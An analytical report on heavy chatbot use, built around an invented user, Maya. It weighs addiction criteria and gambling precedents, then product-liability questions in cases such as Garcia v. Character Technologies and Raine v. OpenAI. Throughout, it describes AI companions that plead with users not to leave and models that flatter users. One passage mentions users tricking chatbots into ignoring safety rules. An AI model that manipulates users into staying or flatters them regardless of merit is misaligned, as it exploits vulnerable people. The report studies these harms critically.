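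Pickard nevertheless denies that blame follows from control. A person is responsible for what she does if she had a choice and some control over it. To blame her is to respond with hostility, such as anger or contempt, as though she deserved it. A good therapist holds a patient responsible without blaming him. She asks what he will do differently next week, without despising him for what he did last week. Blame can hinder treatment by causing shame, which is one of the feelings that people use drugs to escape.

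This fits Maya well. Friends who tell her she can't help it are probably wrong, and may discourage her from trying again. Calling her pathetic gives her one more reason to seek comfort from an AI that always praises her. Her friends would do better to ask which evenings are hardest and arrange to see her then.

The company would misuse Pickard's view if it told Maya only that she is responsible. The therapist's question is fair partly because the therapist is helping the patient to change. A company that asks Maya to control herself while its product sends her messages pleading with her to stay makes that harder. The argument against blaming her also doesn't extend to the company, because its managers have time to think about what to send her and no craving to excuse them.

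### Whether heavy AI use counts as an addiction

Gaming disorder is the closest recognised diagnosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) includes it in ICD-11, the current edition of its international classification of diseases, and WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the requirements. If they applied to chatbots, Maya would meet some of them:

| Requirement | Maya |
|---|---|
| Impaired control | Probably, since she has twice tried and failed to cut down |
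| Growing priority over other interests and daily activities | Partly, since she sees her friends less |
| Continuing despite negative consequences | Yes, if the chats are what cost her the time with friends |
| Significant impairment of personal, social, working or other important areas of life | Unclear |
| Normally at least 12 months | No, only four months |

She would not normally qualify yet, although she might in eight months. The last two requirements exclude people who are just enthusiastic or having a difficult few months. Vasiliu (2026) notes in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* that neither ICD-11 nor the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5-TR, lists any disorder of AI use. But ICD-11 has a residual category for other addictive behaviours, which a clinician could use for a severe case.

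Researchers have published questionnaires that they say measure addiction to AI or dependence on it. Most use questions from research on other addictions. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found scales adapted from ones for smartphones, social media and computers. One study took seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction. A measure of "functional dependence" mostly measured trust in the AI's answers. Five of the studies reused another scale that covers the fear of becoming obsolete, which people can feel without using AI much.

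Borrowing criteria from gaming addiction creates a circular argument. Researchers assume that AI addiction would involve tolerance and withdrawal because gaming addiction does, ask people about these symptoms, and then count those who agree as addicted. Vasiliu warns of this, and Dagnino and colleagues conclude that most scales presuppose the addiction model instead of testing it. The better scales at least start with interviews with users. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, combined interviews with theories of problematic internet use to develop 20 questions about loss of control, withdrawal, mood and negative effects.

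Adding the answers into a single score creates another problem. On one six-question scale that Vasiliu describes, people rate preoccupation, loss of control, mood regulation, tolerance, discomfort without the AI, and conflict with the rest of life, each from 1 to 5. A novelist who happily works with a chatbot all day might score 5 for preoccupation and tolerance, 4 for mood, 3 for discomfort, and 1 for loss of control and conflict. Maya might score 3 for preoccupation and tolerance, 4 for mood, loss of control and conflict, and 1 for discomfort. Both would total 19, although only Maya's use is a problem. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions single-score scales for social media for similar reasons.

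High published rates of AI dependence therefore deserve suspicion. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents that classed 17% as dependent at first and 24% a semester later, and a survey of students in Zimbabwe that found addictive patterns in 33%. These rates are more than a hundred times the 0.15% of weekly users in whom OpenAI detects signs of heightened emotional attachment. The groups and definitions differ, but such a large gap suggests that the questionnaires count a lot of ordinary use as dependence. At least one popular scale has no clinical cut-off, as *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* acknowledges.

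The Chinese study is more useful on cause and effect. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. Using AI to escape bad feelings or to replace company explained the link, while using it for fun or to get things done did not.

### What young adults and teenagers report

The questionnaires also poorly capture what users mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed that they were dependent. On average, even those 74 disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales. They typically disagreed that they felt uneasy, anxious or upset without AI, while the other respondents typically disagreed strongly.

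The young adults instead described turning to AI first for nearly everything, handing over learning and decisions, and feeling their own abilities fade. One programmer had gone from writing code to reviewing it and noticed their skills weakening. The paper concludes that the scales need to change. Alternatively, people may call themselves dependent on AI the way they depend on a car, which can be a problem but isn't an addiction. The scales did partly match people's own reports, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 on the items that distinguished the two groups.

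People who felt dependent on AI typically used it several times a day, while the others used it several times a week. Session length did not clearly separate the two groups, but the researchers counted only large differences, so it may still matter somewhat. Reminders every three hours would miss people who make many short visits.

Teenagers' accounts sound much more like addiction. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. One teenager had spent 89 hours on the app in a week, and another had skipped classes to use it. In 19% of the posts, teenagers were frustrated that they could not stop or cut back, and in 13% they put the app before everything else.

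The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", so the percentages don't apply to teenage users in general. Even in this selected group, only 15 posts described quitting and then going back, and 5 described needing more and more use. The researchers also sorted the posts rather generously into six standard components of addiction. For example, they counted anger at app updates as withdrawal, though customers also complain about updates to many products they aren't addicted to. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which covers 248,830 Reddit posts, similarly relabels tolerance as "attachment to chatbot", although someone can be deeply attached to a chatbot without needing to use it more and more.

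A later, larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026), collected quotations from 3,930 posts that software had judged likely to come from teenagers. One user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Another kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real. The researchers can't verify anyone's age and don't generalise beyond these posts.

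*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that chatbot addiction is a distinct phenomenon. It draws on 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own use as addictive. Some were absorbed in fictional role-play, some were attached to a companion, and a few were caught up in asking endless questions. The researchers suggest that all three groups shared the ability to get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort.

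Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described preoccupation, 32% conflict with other parts of life, and 23% a failure to cut down. People don't list every symptom in a Reddit post, so the true shares may be higher. The study gives fairly convincing evidence that some users feel they have lost control and suffer for it. But because it selected people who say they are addicted, it can't show how common addiction is or whether a clinician would agree with them.

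### The case for "problematic use"

Some researchers want to drop the word addiction. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that the term requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, which studies of chatbots had not provided. It describes the concern as a familiar panic about a new technology and warns that this panic will lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation. The newer accounts from Reddit suggest that some users do have serious trouble, but they do not remove the need for clinical evidence.

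Vasiliu prefers the term "problematic use" and suggests four provisional signs: loss of control, impaired functioning, relying on the chatbot to manage one's feelings, and continuing despite knowing the harm. Maya shows loss of control and relies on the chatbot to manage her feelings. She probably also continues despite knowing the harm, and her functioning may be impaired. The term usefully describes her trouble without assuming that it works like heroin addiction. She can also get help under this term in the fourth month, without having to wait until the twelfth.

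Vasiliu reports a case that shows how practical such help can be. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all modelled on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the five with two sisterly characters and leave out romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. One case proves little, but the treatment did not require anyone to decide whether he was an addict, and it included changing the chatbot.

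The milder term also has drawbacks. Some people take a problem seriously only once it has a medical name, and insurers may pay to treat only a recognised disorder. But calling Maya an addict could lead people to look for the fault in her rather than in the product. The history of gambling shows that this can benefit an industry.

### Gambling as a precedent

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years among slot-machine players and designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Heavy players told her that they played less to win than to stay in "the zone", a trance in which time and worries disappeared. The designers helped by removing pauses, replacing levers with buttons and coins with electronic credits. Newer machines let players bet on many lines at once, and played the sounds of a win even when someone staked a dollar and got only 30 cents back. Schüll concluded that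 the addiction arises from the interaction between player and machine, so nobody can explain it by studying the player alone.

The industry and many governments preferred "responsible gambling". In the Reno model, an influential 2004 framework, the researchers Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer left the final decision to gamble with the individual and asked the industry to help people make an informed choice. In practice this has meant leaflets, warnings, voluntary limits and schemes that let people ban themselves from gambling. The model has a reasonable basis, since most people who gamble do so without serious trouble and would resent restrictions.

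Public-health critics say the "responsible gambling" approach leaves the machines as they are. Linda Hancock and Garry Smith argued in 2017 that it had given regulators an excuse not to demand safer products. The industry also has a conflict of interest, because curing problem gamblers would be very expensive for the companies. In 2010 Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that these gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines. The Claims Journal commentary draws a similar lesson for AI. Its author accepts that users have some responsibility but gives the largest role to the technology companies, which hold the usage data and profit from engagement, and notes that appeals to moderation have not been enough with other addictions.

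Evidence on voluntary limits is mixed. In a randomised trial with about 4,300 online slot players in Finland, prompting people to set a deposit limit of any size did not reduce their losses. The apparent conflict with Allcott and colleagues' result may arise because gamblers could choose a limit too high to matter, while people who join a study of screen time may be more willing to choose a low one.

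Compulsory changes have a better record. Norway removed its slot machines in 2007 and later brought in slower ones with mandatory loss limits. Gambling and gambling problems fell after the removal, with little sign that people had switched to other games. Since 2021, British regulators have banned online slots from celebrating losses as wins and required at least 2.5 seconds between spins. These rules apply to features of the product, as would a ban on chatbots pleading with users not to leave.

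Self-exclusion lets gamblers ask companies to refuse them service. Ladouceur and colleagues spent up to two years following 161 people who had banned themselves from casinos in Quebec, and found that their urge to gamble weakened and their problems eased. The study had no comparison group, and people who sign up have already decided to stop, so some would have improved anyway. Relatively few problem gamblers enrol, and a ban from one casino does little if another is nearby. Britain addresses this with a single register covering all licensed online gambling companies.

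AI differs from gambling in ways that affect which gambling rules a regulator should copy. A slot machine takes more money the longer someone plays, whereas a customer who pays a flat monthly fee for AI uses more of the company's computing power with every extra hour. The company still gains if attachment stops her from cancelling, as with the user in Namvarpour and colleagues' newer study who kept renewing because losing access felt unbearable. Assistants are also far more useful than slot machines. Maya could not ban herself from hers without making her job harder, and a national register of people barred from chatbots would be absurd.

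A more limited rule from British gambling would suit Maya better. Customers can lower their deposit limit immediately but must wait at least 24 hours to raise it. If Maya's bedtime setting worked the same way, she could move it earlier at any time, but a request at midnight to move it later would affect only the following night. When she made the request, both the pleasure and the harm of the extra chat would lie in the future, so using the numbers above, she would value it at −1.2 and leave the setting alone. The work functions could stay available all night.

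## When a reliance-inducing design counts as a product defect

If Maya sued the company, her lawyer could use a bedtime setting like this one as evidence that a safer version was feasible. Maya would have to show that the assistant is legally a product, that its design was defective, that the defect caused her harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. All four points are uncertain for AI. She would not have to prove that anyone meant to hurt her.

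### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

State judges made most of American product liability law, often drawing on the Restatements, summaries of the law by a body of lawyers and scholars. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) recounts that judges tended to extend this law when a new technology brought new dangers. In the 19th century, people could usually sue only the seller they had bought from, a rule that courts abandoned in response to the car. Mass production then made it hard for consumers to find out what had gone wrong in a factory, and by the 1960s courts were holding even careful manufacturers liable.

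A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its blueprint, such as when a hairline crack makes one bottle of Coca-Cola explode. It has a design defect when the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous, even if every bottle matches it. It has a warning defect when the company fails to tell people about a risk that isn't obvious.

The manufacturing defect category doesn't fit AI well. Every user gets the same model, so a fault such as flattery looks more like a bad design than a flaw in a single unit. A lawyer could still argue that a model departs from its intended design when it flatters people against the developer's own published rules.

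Maya's best claim concerns the design, because a warning claim would probably not help her much. She would have to persuade the court that she would have acted differently if the company had warned her that the assistant could be hard to stop using, yet she kept using it after discovering this herself. The most recent Restatement on products also advises that a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted.

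She could bring that claim in negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care, or in strict liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. If the company tested the goodnight message thoroughly but missed its effect on lonely users, the testing would be a good defence to negligence. It would be no defence to strict liability if the message made the product defective. In design cases the two claims differ less than this suggests, because a court deciding whether a design is unreasonable weighs much the same risks and costs as a careful company would have.

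### How courts judge a design

Under the consumer-expectations test, which the Restatement adopted in 1965, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for a new van whose brakes fail, but less well for an AI companion, because people who buy one expect to become attached to it and may have no clear idea when that attachment becomes excessive.

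In 1994, California's Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. A jury could perhaps apply it to the goodnight message, since people know how a goodbye normally goes, but could hardly apply it to the weight a developer gives user approval in training. Expectations can also fall. If every AI companion pleaded with its users to stay, people would come to expect it, and the design would pass the test.

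Most courts now judge designs by some form of risk-utility test, which compares a design's dangers with its advantages. The hardest version for claimants to meet is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, from 1998. It treats a design as defective if the claimant can identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and if omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant may not need an alternative if the product is so dangerous and so useless that no company should sell it. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this version.

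California law makes it easier for claimants to win. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man was operating a loader on uneven ground when it began to tip. He jumped off, and falling timber hit him. The state's Supreme Court held that a claimant can win by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

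Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the current California jury instruction, which tells jurors to consider how grave and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had.

### What companionship is worth

Consider an invented companion with one million users. Each year its way of discouraging goodbyes causes 1,000 serious cases of harm that a safer design would avoid. If a court values each case at $20,000, the avoidable harm is $20 million. The safer design would cost the company $4 million. It would also make the companion less enjoyable, and the result depends on how much that matters:

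| | Small loss of enjoyment | Large loss of enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost to the company | $4 million | $4 million |
| Benefit that users lose | $8 million | $18 million |
| Total cost of the safer design | $12 million | $22 million |
| Is the original design defective? | Yes | No |

The answer changes when the lost benefit reaches $16 million, or $16 per user per year. So the case depends on whether the average user would lose $8 or $18 worth of companionship a year, and nobody knows how to measure that precisely enough.

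What subscribers pay is a poor guide, because many people use the free version and some who pay would rather be without the habit. In the phone experiment by Allcott and his co-authors, self-control problems caused an estimated 31% of use. If a court therefore ignored 31% of the $18 million, $12.4 million would remain. The safer design would then cost $16.4 million in total, and the original would be defective again. The figure of $20,000 a case is just as debatable. At $25,000, the harm would be $25 million and the original design would fail in both columns.

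When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the evidence shows only that the lost benefit is between $8 million and $18 million, the claimant probably loses under section 2(b) and the company probably loses in California.

The sum compares two versions of the companion, so any benefit they share cancels out. A companion that comforts thousands of lonely people can still be defective if it would comfort them almost as well without the pleading. In the right-hand column, an $18 loss to each of a million people, plus the company's $4 million, outweighs $20,000 of harm to each of a thousand. Jurors may reasonably refuse to let a small pleasure for many outweigh serious harm to a few.

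### What a safer version of a model would be

A safer design is less obvious for a trained model, which may answer the same message differently each time, than for a loader, which an engineer can draw with a wider base.

The easiest alternative designs don't change the model. If separate software triggers Maya's goodnight message, the company could delete the trigger. If the plea comes from the model, the company could rewrite its standing instructions or retrain it with less weight on user approval. Retraining may alter a lot of other behaviour, so a claimant would have to compare how often each version shows a given behaviour. An expert could give both versions the same 10,000 goodbyes and find that the original pleads in 3,000 of them and the retrained version in 100. The company's expert could then check whether the retrained version had become worse at, say, recognising a crisis.

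Sometimes the alternative design already exists. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it restored a version people had been using a few days before. A claimant could also point to Flourish, the wellness app that sent no manipulative messages when users said goodbye, though the maker of a romantic companion would reply that it sells a different kind of product.

Ramakrishnan thinks the idea of an alternative design often doesn't suit AI, because developers discover a model's weights through automated trial and error more than they design them. If a company releases a model without noticing its harmful tendency, he argues, the real complaint is about the company's testing, and asking jurors to imagine another design will confuse them. Sharkey, whom he quotes, responds that choices about training data and testing can also support a product claim.

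In reliance cases, his objection is strong when nobody chose the tendency that caused the harm, but much weaker when the company selected the reward signals, wrote the persona and scheduled the notifications. A 2025 California law also bars companies from using the defence that the AI acted on its own.

### Proving that the safer version would have helped

A claimant normally has to show that the defect more likely than not caused her injury. That can be impossible even when the defect plainly hurts people.

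Suppose that 500 of the invented companion's users would have come to serious harm even with the safer design. The 1,000 extra cases bring the total to 1,500, so the design caused two-thirds of them, and any one of the 1,500 users was probably harmed by it. Now suppose that 4,000 would have come to serious harm anyway. The design still causes 1,000 extra cases and $20 million of harm, but those are only a fifth of all the cases. On these figures alone, no user can show that the design probably caused her harm.

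Statistics alone can prove that a design caused a particular user's harm only if the design more than doubles the risk, so that it accounts for more than half of the cases among its users. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models accounted for roughly one in six cases of a pattern that might signal dependency, far below that threshold.

Maya's own records might be better evidence. The logs could show that on sixty evenings she said goodnight at eleven, received the plea and stayed for another hour. They could instead show that she usually left within a minute and that her friendships would have suffered anyway.

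Courts sometimes relax the rule. Many presume that people would have heeded a proper warning, because this is hard to prove. Ramakrishnan also points to *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman fell fatally ill after taking twice the maximum dose of a drug on a hospital's instructions. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind then happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. This would help Maya, because the plea is dangerous precisely because it keeps people from leaving.

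### What the court decided in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), decided by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used the app for ten months, died by suicide in February 2024. The judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and at that stage a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

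The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, which would put it outside product liability. The court held that it is a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia objected to content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also alleged that the app was defectively designed because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters with human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

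Some lawyers have described this holding as broader than it is. Ramakrishnan writes that the court held such chatbots to be products but omits the qualification. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, report that the court saw the claims as aimed at the chatbot's architecture and stressed its "reinforcement loops". But the court acknowledged that some of the claims were about content, and its reasoning on this point does not mention reinforcement loops. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* states the limit correctly.

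The court's line between design and expression is hard to draw in Maya's case. A plea to stay is expression, but a policy of sending one at every goodbye looks like design. Garcia's list included human mannerisms such as stuttering and "Uhm", which also reach the user as text, so a feature can consist of words and still count as design. By that reasoning, a tendency to praise people whatever they do might also count as design, though a single compliment would not.

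The court also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had supplied technology for the underlying model and helped build the model into the app. So a model developer could be liable for a companion that another company sells.

*Garcia* was the ruling of one federal trial judge applying Florida law, so other courts are free to disagree. In 2023 a California state court held that social media platforms are not products but allowed negligence claims against them. A federal court there allowed product liability claims about particular features of the platforms. No appeals court will review *Garcia*, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle.

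### The free-speech objection

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what a chatbot writes. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave this argument "only a cursory analysis", although courts had rejected similar lawsuits against other media for decades. The judge cited some of those decisions herself, including one about a violent video game and one about *Dungeons & Dragons*.

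She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech. She took up Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubt, from a Supreme Court case on social media, about whether a person is still making an expressive choice when an AI decides what to remove.

The free-speech objection is strong against liability for ideas. If a jury could punish a company because its chatbot took a gloomy view of friendship, companies would soon make their chatbots bland. The objection has little force against liability for missing age checks or late-night notifications, which a court can assess without considering what the chatbot says. Liability for flattery falls in between, because a rule against praising people regardless of merit would limit what a chatbot may write but would not favour one opinion over another.

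### Product liability or negligence

In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero argues for applying product liability to AI companions. She argues that companies design them for profit, by encouraging engagement and dependence, and put users' interests second at best. A companion built this way could have a design defect, and a company that knows its product harms vulnerable people should at least warn them. Courts could develop the standards case by case while users continued to benefit from companions.

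Her description of the incentives is plausible, but a wish to maximise engagement is not in itself a defect, since novelists also want to keep people reading. Under the risk-utility test, a claimant still has to show that a particular feature does more harm than a safer one would, which raises the same difficulties of measurement and proof.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis for claims, though he does not rule out product liability. His first reason is that negligence covers more cases, because product liability applies only when someone sells or commercially distributes a product. If OpenAI gave away GPT-4o's weights, as campaigners asked it to, and had no commercial motive, a teenager harmed by a downloaded copy probably could not bring a product liability claim against the company. She could still argue that OpenAI was negligent in releasing the model.

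Negligence also lets a jury look at everything the company did, including its testing, monitoring and updates. In *Garcia* the negligence claim went ahead because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Voinea and colleagues base moral responsibility on the same two grounds, foreseeability and control.

His other main reason is that strict liability can deter too much. In the right-hand column of the table, the safer design costs more than it saves. If the company had to pay for all the harm its design causes, keeping that design would cost it $20 million. Switching would cost it $4 million plus any lost revenue, which might be only $3 million if most people use the free version. So the company would switch, and its users would lose $18 million worth of enjoyment that never appeared in its accounts.

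This is a good argument against making companies pay for every harm, but a much weaker one against the risk-utility test, which counts what users would lose. Ramakrishnan himself says this test is close to negligence. The test could still deter companies too much, because jurors see the injured person in court but not the many satisfied users.

Liability can also discourage companies from studying their products' effects. A company that ran a long trial to learn whether praise harms heavy users would be producing evidence for claimants' lawyers. Sharkey expects the opposite effect, since the threat of lawsuits makes drug companies keep monitoring medicines after they go on sale. But drug companies, unlike AI companies, also face a regulator that requires trials before it approves a product. Both scholars want regulation before release as well as lawsuits afterwards.

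In most states, Maya would probably lose either kind of claim, even if the design were plainly defective. Product liability typically compensates physical injury and property damage, and negligence covers purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan would widen negligence to cover emotional harm from AI behaviour that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, such as sexual conversations with a child, but a clingy goodnight message is far less serious than that.

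### The European Union's new rules

The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to treat software, including AI, as a product. The revised directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and a substantial update after that date counts as a new product.

Claimants have to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused damage, but they do not have to prove that the company was careless. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, the needs of its intended users, and the effects of any ability to keep learning after sale. They can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

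The directive covers psychological harm if it is "medically recognised". Its preamble describes this as harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment, and refers to the WHO's classification of diseases. Depression caused by an AI companion could therefore qualify. Maya's lost evenings and neglected friends would not, because she has no diagnosis. If her trouble lasted and a clinician diagnosed it as one of ICD-11's "other" addictive disorders, she might have a claim. Who gets compensation could thus depend on whether heavy AI use counts as an addiction, which is disputed. Courts have not yet interpreted the new wording.

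### Bills and duties of care in the United States

Congress has not passed anything similar. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the main proposal, the AI LEAD Act, on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Hawley asked why parents who can sue the maker of a defective toy car should not be able to sue an AI company, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

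The US Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) closely follows section 2(b). A claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". Juries could infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive these rights, and states could keep stronger protections.

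The bill's definition of harm is unusually wide. It includes the "distortion of a person's behavior" in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). The blog reasonably questions what that means and how anyone would show it, but the clause is also the most likely way for someone like Maya to get compensation, if a jury found the pleading offensive enough. The blog adds that a product that broke a safety rule would automatically count as defective under the bill, whereas the European directive only presumes a defect.

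As of June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025), listed no action on the bill after its introduction.

California's SB 243 requires notices and also lets people sue for certain injuries from companion chatbots. An Illinois bill, *SB3502*, defines a "synthetic relationship" as a series of interactions in which an AI mimics human interaction and emotional responses. Although the bill concerns product liability, its design claim requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is the test for negligence.

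Other proposals would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. In September 2026, senators were negotiating one for AI companies (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask companies for proof that they were taking such steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The senators had catastrophes in mind, so the duty would probably not cover emotional dependence. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it might even leave users with less protection.

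In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A user harmed by their own use of a product may not count as a third party.

A duty aimed at chatbots would be more relevant. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for one requiring companies to guard against foreseeable harm to children, test for it and publish the results. According to the advocacy group, no federal law specifically requires such tests. A testing duty would partly answer Ramakrishnan's worry that companies have reason not to look for harm. It would also protect people before they were hurt, which matters when a company may be unable to pay afterwards. Character.AI, for example, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

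## How courts weigh the user's conduct against the design

Even if Maya proved that the assistant's design was defective, the company could argue that she caused much of the harm herself by continuing to open the app after deciding to use it less. Lawyers can base several defences on this argument, some of which would defeat her claim outright, while others would only reduce her compensation.

### Defences that point to the user

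The company's boldest defense is that the user misused the product. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim completely only if it alone caused the harm and was so unusual that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb is misuse, for example, but furniture makers can foresee it. Maya isn't misusing her assistant even in that sense. The company has a better argument when a user spends an hour tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, though developers know that people try this and test their models against it.

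A company may also argue that the user broke its terms of use, for example by signing up as a child without a parent's permission. But a company can foresee that people will do what it forbids. American courts also generally don't let the seller of a new product use small print to escape liability for physical injury. A breach is more useful to the company as evidence that the user was careless.

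Assumption of risk applies to people who knowingly accept a danger. Someone who plays touch football accepts the ordinary knocks of the game and can't sue over them. If someone else has made the game more dangerous than it needs to be, California courts treat the player's decision to keep playing as possible carelessness, which may reduce the damages but doesn't end the case. Under that approach, the goodnight message would be an added danger.

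Companies also point to illnesses that the user already had. If Maya had recovered from depression and the product brought it back, the company could not use her fragility as a defence, because a wrongdoer has to pay for all the harm they cause, even when the victim was unusually vulnerable. If she was already depressed and would have lost her job anyway, the company would owe her only for what the product made worse.

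A company can also deny that its product made any difference. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which breaks the causal link to someone else's earlier carelessness. They make exceptions if the carelessness produced an impulse the person could not control, or if the defendant had a special duty to protect that person. Whether a family receives anything can therefore depend on how much control the distressed user still had.

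### What a share of the fault does to an award

Comparative fault is the defence most likely to matter in a case like Maya's. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the court reduces the damages by the claimant's share. Suppose Maya had developed serious depression, and a jury valued the harm at $1 million and found her 60% at fault. In states with pure comparative fault, such as California and New York, she would receive $400,000. Most other states give nothing to a claimant who bears more than half the fault, and some also give nothing to one who bears exactly half. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, still reject negligence claims by anyone who shares any of the fault.

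| Maya's share of the fault | Pure comparative fault | No recovery above half | No recovery with any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 51% | $490,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

If a user has $1 million in damages, raising her share of the fault from 50% to 51% reduces her recovery by $10,000 in California and by $500,000 in a state that bars recovery for plaintiffs who are more than half at fault. Florida switched from California's rule to the bar in 2023.

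The defences can also combine. If $300,000 of the $1 million came from an illness she would have had anyway, the design caused at most $700,000 of harm. If she bore 60% of the fault, she would receive $280,000, even in California.

Jurors get little guidance on how to assign percentages of fault, and the same fact can help either side. Maya's two failed attempts to cut down show that she tried to protect herself, but also that she knew about the problem, which makes her continued use look careless. If the company had offered her a bedtime setting and she had ignored it, that would count against her more clearly. If she were 14, the jurors would have to compare her with a reasonably careful 14-year-old, which would usually lower her share.

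### The smoker's free choice

For decades, cigarette companies argued that smoking was the user's choice because smokers knew the risks and could quit, while also disputing the science behind those risks. In 1988 a federal jury in New Jersey found that the cigarette maker Liggett should have warned Rose Cipollone about smoking before 1966, but held her 80% responsible for her lung cancer. New Jersey law bars recovery by anyone more than half responsible for their own injury, so her estate got nothing on that claim. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had assured smokers in its advertising that its cigarettes were safe, but an appeals court later set the award aside.

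The defence lost much of its force in the 1990s. Internal documents showed that the companies had long known nicotine was addictive, so the smoker's choice looked less free and less informed. The defence was also weaker against state governments, which sued to recover the cost of treating smokers and had not made the choice to smoke themselves. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

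### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known AI case involving these defences began after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had talked to ChatGPT extensively in the months before. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that his parents sued on 26 August, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI could block conversations about self-harm as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. In effect, they argue that OpenAI already used a safer alternative design for another purpose.

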